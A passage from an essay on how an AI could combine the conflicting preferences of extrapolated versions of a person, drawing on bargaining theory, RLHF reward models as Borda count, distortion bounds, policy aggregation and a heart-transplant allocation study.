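In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of the weighted sum. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison an open question. For versions of one person, I think the weighted sum is better if the weights are probabilities, and bargaining is better if they are shares in a compromise. In *What are the key uncertainties that are well-suited to a parliamentary approach?* (2025), Moss similarly recommends parliaments where values seem incommensurable, or where people want to take account of views they think unlikely.

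Extrapolation may also give the versions more to trade. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* analyses two people who at first split what looks like a single good evenly. If refining their values shows them that the good has two aspects and that each person cares only about a different one, both can have everything they want. Similarly, A might discover that it cares mainly about the river and its birds, and B that it wants houses near the road. But they might also discover that they both want the riverbank, which would leave them with a conflict to settle.

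Some delegates of this kind already exist, although they represent people's current views. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents start from a person's views and deliberate for that person. It warns that representation creates a "legitimacy gap", because representatives make decisions that the people they represent haven't made themselves. The gap would be wider with A and B, because the landowner could tell a Habermolt agent what to say but has never met either of them.

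## Evidence from AI systems and experiments that combine people's stated preferences

Researchers have tried several ways of combining preferences, both with real people and in working AI systems. They used preferences that people stated or that a program inferred from people's choices. No participant first gained vast knowledge or spent years thinking, so the results test only the combining step. They can't show how many versions of a person extrapolation would produce, or how much those versions would disagree.

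### What people judge to be a fair compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the weighted sum or to the product in Nash's bargaining rule. American adults imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten waits or journeys, make medical visits cheaper, or lengthen lives. Participants chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

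In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while the second saves every group $51. The first proposal has the larger total savings ($203 versus $153), but the second has the larger product (51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651 versus 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201). A third proposal is worse by both measures.

Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and the conditions differed in which charts, if any, people saw. Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the product and the sum gave different results. Without charts, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. People preferred the product even when they saw only a chart that drew each proposal's total as an area, which should have made the sum easier to see. They also preferred it to a sum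 with a penalty for inequality and to judging each proposal by its worst-off group.

The answers from people who saw no charts are weaker evidence. When both rules favoured the same proposal, these people picked it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People who saw charts picked it 64% to 76% of the time.

The scenarios also measured every gain from a starting point near zero, and the starting point can change which proposal has the higher product. If each group were already saving $100 through another scheme and we counted that too, the products would become 101 × 201 × 201 = 4,080,501 and 151 × 151 × 151 = 3,442,951, so the unequal proposal would now have the higher product. Many people would probably still prefer the equal one. If so, the product happened to match their judgements in these scenarios, but they weren't using it to judge.

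For versions of one person, the result supports a rule like Nash's if the weights are shares in a compromise, but it is much weaker evidence if they are probabilities. Suppose the three groups were three equally likely guesses about one patient's situation. The first proposal would give that patient a two-thirds chance of saving $101 and a one-third chance of saving $1, an average of about $68. The second would save them $51 for certain. Many people would accept the first proposal as a gamble, even though they would reject it as a division between groups. Moore and colleagues suggest using their method to study a single person who wants a burger but worries about animals, though they note that the assumptions may not carry over even if the formulas do.

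The two rules may not disagree often in practice. In a dataset of values that count for or against various actions, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases. In another, about whom a self-driving car should save, they disagreed in 89 of 12,600. These figures are rough because they depend on how one converts the data into utilities.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to a 2023 version of GPT-4, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the two rules led to different choices, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules led to the same choice, in scenarios built from the same few numbers as the one above, GPT-4 mostly picked it no more often than chance. It did better in scenarios with more varied numbers. Evidently, something besides the two rules was affecting its answers. Today's models are far more capable, so this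 result is weak evidence of how they would answer.

An AI that knew exactly what each person wanted, and could perfectly apply different rules for combining their preferences, would still have to choose a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to apply a rule from its choice of rule when nobody has specified one, and asks who has the authority to make that choice. It uses ratings for which two established rules pick different options. For example, if two friends rate one restaurant 5 and 2 and another 3 and 3, the first has the higher total and the second has the higher minimum. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that recording people's disagreements doesn't determine what an AI should do about them, since equal weights, consensus and helping the worst-off reflect different moral priorities.

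### How a reward model combines its raters

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's comparisons. A rater reads two answers and picks the better one. A program called a reward model then learns to give every answer a score, so that the scores predict which answer raters will pick. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer a beats answer b is

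$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b}}$$

where s_a and s_b are the two scores. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model usually has no information about which rater made which comparison. It gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree, so it combines their preferences although nobody has chosen a rule or weights. A rater who makes twice as many comparisons has roughly twice the influence.

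Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there is "hidden context", the scores learned by this process rank answers by Borda count, the points system from the earlier voting example. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of winning a comparison. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, income or interpretation of the instructions.

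Training raises an answer's score when it wins more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it when it wins fewer. The scores settle when the predicted and actual win rates match, apart from a small correction that stops any score from growing without limit. If raters compare every pair equally often, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score.

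This can differ from the average utility. Suppose five raters compare three uses for the land, with all their utilities on a common scale. Three raters share one set of utilities, and the other two share another.

| Option | Utility for three raters | Utility for two raters | Average utility | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| City | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
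| Mine | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

The wilderness beats each of the other options by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The city wins 40% of its comparisons with the wilderness and all of its comparisons with the mine, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives the city the highest score, even though most raters prefer the wilderness and it has the highest average utility. If nobody had asked about the mine, the wilderness would have come first. An AI that learned what A and B want from pairwise comparisons would have the same problem, and whoever chose the pairs could change the result.

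Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile across raters, where its percentile for a rater is the share of options that the rater likes less. Standard preference learning is therefore a weighted sum that first replaces everyone's utilities with percentiles, which is in effect another normalisation. This limits the influence of a fanatical version, because an option's percentile cannot exceed 100%, however much that version wants it. It also leaves out how much a minority has at stake.

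One example is a chatbot that advises high-school students about college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain 10, the average gain is 1.2. But users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

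If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would fall to −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right, but every rater would make the same choices as before. Such comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, and the researchers prove that no method relying on them can always recover the ranking by average utility. Learning does recover that ranking if raters differ from the average only by random noise that follows the same pattern for every option. This condition might hold for an AI's errors in simulating one correct version, but not when two legitimate versions conflict.

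The same researchers trained reward models on comparisons between answers. Half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, which resembles one person with two conflicting aims. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harm comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, while a model trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time.

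They then trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The better of two designs reduced the rate to 13.4%, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. An AI could similarly keep the spread of ratings from different versions of a person, and avoid options that some of them consider terrible. But the experiment used the point below which only 1% of the estimated scores fall. With a cut-off that low, a fanatical version with slightly more than 1% of the weight could block almost anything.

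### How much comparisons leave out

Later work examines how much utility people can lose when an AI learns only from comparisons. Raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, especially when they are nearly indifferent, so how consistently they choose an answer is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that someone who values one answer d units more than another picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where utilities are between 0 and 1 and β measures how reliably choices follow them. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

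They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get only about 40% of the average utility they could have had, even with an unlimited number of users.

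When β is large, Borda count has a distortion at least about twice this minimum. The difference can be much larger in practice. Companies usually keep the trained chatbot close to the model they started with, and under that restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback (unrelated to Nash's bargaining rule), stays near the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any alternative.

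These are worst cases, and Borda count often does well. *Optimal Voting* (2026) lists several results in its favour. For example, Weber showed that if voters' utilities are independent and evenly spread over the same interval, Borda count comes to maximise total utility as the number of voters grows. It is more likely to do badly when one side of a dispute cares far more than the other, as in the Pell Grant example. Extrapolation could produce such a case if one version of a person developed much stronger wishes than the rest.

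The work closest to the problem of combining a person's possible selves studies conflict within one person. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking of the rules an automated system could follow. When asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers, a person may be unable to give an answer they regard as morally authoritative. If the survey forces them to pick, their answer can't be distinguished from a confident choice or a random one. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately.

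Comparisons can also miss priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose the landowner wants an AI to treat two villages alike, and doesn't mind whether both get a road or both get a clinic. If the AI asks what each village should get separately, either answer fits this wish, so it could keep asking forever without learning that the landowner wants equal treatment. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected from such data.

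An AI that simulates A and B would therefore need to ask them about whole plans and let them say they are torn. Flanigan and Si's results come from mathematics and simulations, so they don't show how often real people have such priorities. They also don't show whether someone's conflicting priorities would develop into separate versions of that person, or whether more thought would reconcile them.

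### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) starts from the problem that different people's rewards have no common unit. An AI can watch how someone acts and infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The units of these numbers are as arbitrary as those of a utility function, so the AI can't simply add several people's rewards.

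Their solution is to have each person rank the AI's possible policies, or complete plans. Listing them all is impractical, because even 30 situations with two possible actions each allow more than a billion policies. The researchers instead describe each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point, and the points together fill a solid shape. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the shape's volume occupied by policies that the person likes less. Adding these fractions across people gives a Borda count that doesn't depend on anyone's units.

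The same idea works for other rules. Under one, a group can block a policy if its members all prefer a large enough share of other policies to it, and larger groups need a smaller share. For example, 60% of people can block a policy if they all prefer slightly more than 40% of the possible policies to it. Another rule, quantile fairness, is meant to choose a policy that everyone ranks highly, and it did especially well on fairness in the experiments.

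Ranking policies by volume has the same problem with duplicates as variance scaling. Suppose an AI divides a large tract of land between wilderness and city, and A wants as much wilderness as possible while B wants as little as possible. If a policy is just the fraction x of land left wild, A ranks it above a fraction x of all policies and B ranks it above a fraction 1 − x. Maximizing the lower of these two fractions gives an even split.

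Suppose the AI distinguishes two kinds of city, which differ only in the colour of their benches. The possible policies then form a triangle, with one corner for the wilderness and one for each kind of city. A ranks a policy with a fraction x of wilderness above 1 − (1 − x)² of the triangle, and B ranks it above (1 − x)². These shares are equal when x is about 0.29, so the AI would build on 71% of the land because of a distinction neither version cares about. The AI no longer has to compare how strongly A and B hold their wishes, but its designers still influence the result by choosing how to describe the options.

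### Averaging priorities for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, applied a weighted sum to a real dispute about priorities, the allocation of donor hearts. There are too few hearts for everyone who needs one, and an allocation system has several conflicting aims. They used six: extra years of life per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a heart within a year, the transplant rate for each of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels.

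Participants compared pairs of possible results for the whole system. One result might have more years of life per heart but fewer transplants for poor patients. A program estimated how much weight each person gave to each aim after about 40 comparisons on average. Of the 48 people who started, 26 finished, and the analysis excluded the 22 who dropped out. The participants came from academic communities and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so they were not a representative sample of the public or of patients.

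Each person then answered ten more questions as a test. The estimated weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding those where the person said the results were too close to call. Even this very short extrapolation, from someone's last 40 answers to their next ten, was wrong about a fifth of the time. The researchers also asked language models to predict the answers of the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in writing. The best model got 79% right, compared with 82% for the estimated weights on the same questions.

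The researchers combined the participants' preferences by averaging their weights. Years of life got 0.37 of the total weight, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and distance only 0.04. They then trained a program to allocate hearts according to the average weights, and tested it in a simulation based on American records from 2019. On the combined utility function, the current policy scored 66% of what an allocator with perfect foresight could have achieved, and the new one scored 95%. These percentages would change if the scale had a different zero point, but the new policy would still score higher.

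An average of this kind needs a common scale. The researchers rescaled each person's six weights so that their squares add up to one. They note that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to one, but they report no test of whether that would change the result.

The choice of scale could change some decisions. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two aims and another cares equally about both. If each person's weights add up to one, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the first aim gets 75% of the combined weight. If each person's arrow of weights instead has a length of one, the second person's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the first aim's share falls to 71%. A policy that improves the first aim by 0.2 and worsens the second by 0.52 is worth accepting on the first scale but not on the second. The researchers' choice, a length of one, gives more influence to people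 who care about many things. With six aims, someone who cares equally about all of them has about 2.4 times the total weight of someone who cares about only one.

However, the published figures suggest that the new policy would beat the current one on either scale. The new policy did better on every aim except distance. The current policy would do better overall only if distance had at least 2.7 times as much weight as years of life, and it has about a ninth as much. Changing the scale multiplies each person's weights by a number between 1 and about 2.4, so it can't change the ratio between two average weights by more than a factor of about 2.4. The program might still have learned a somewhat different policy on the other scale.

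An AI can act without settling on one scale if the same option is best on every reasonable scale, as with the mixture in the land example. That was possible here because one policy was better in almost every way, whereas A and B want opposite things for the land. Agreement between scales also can't correct for leaving out some people's preferences, such as those of the 22 who dropped out.
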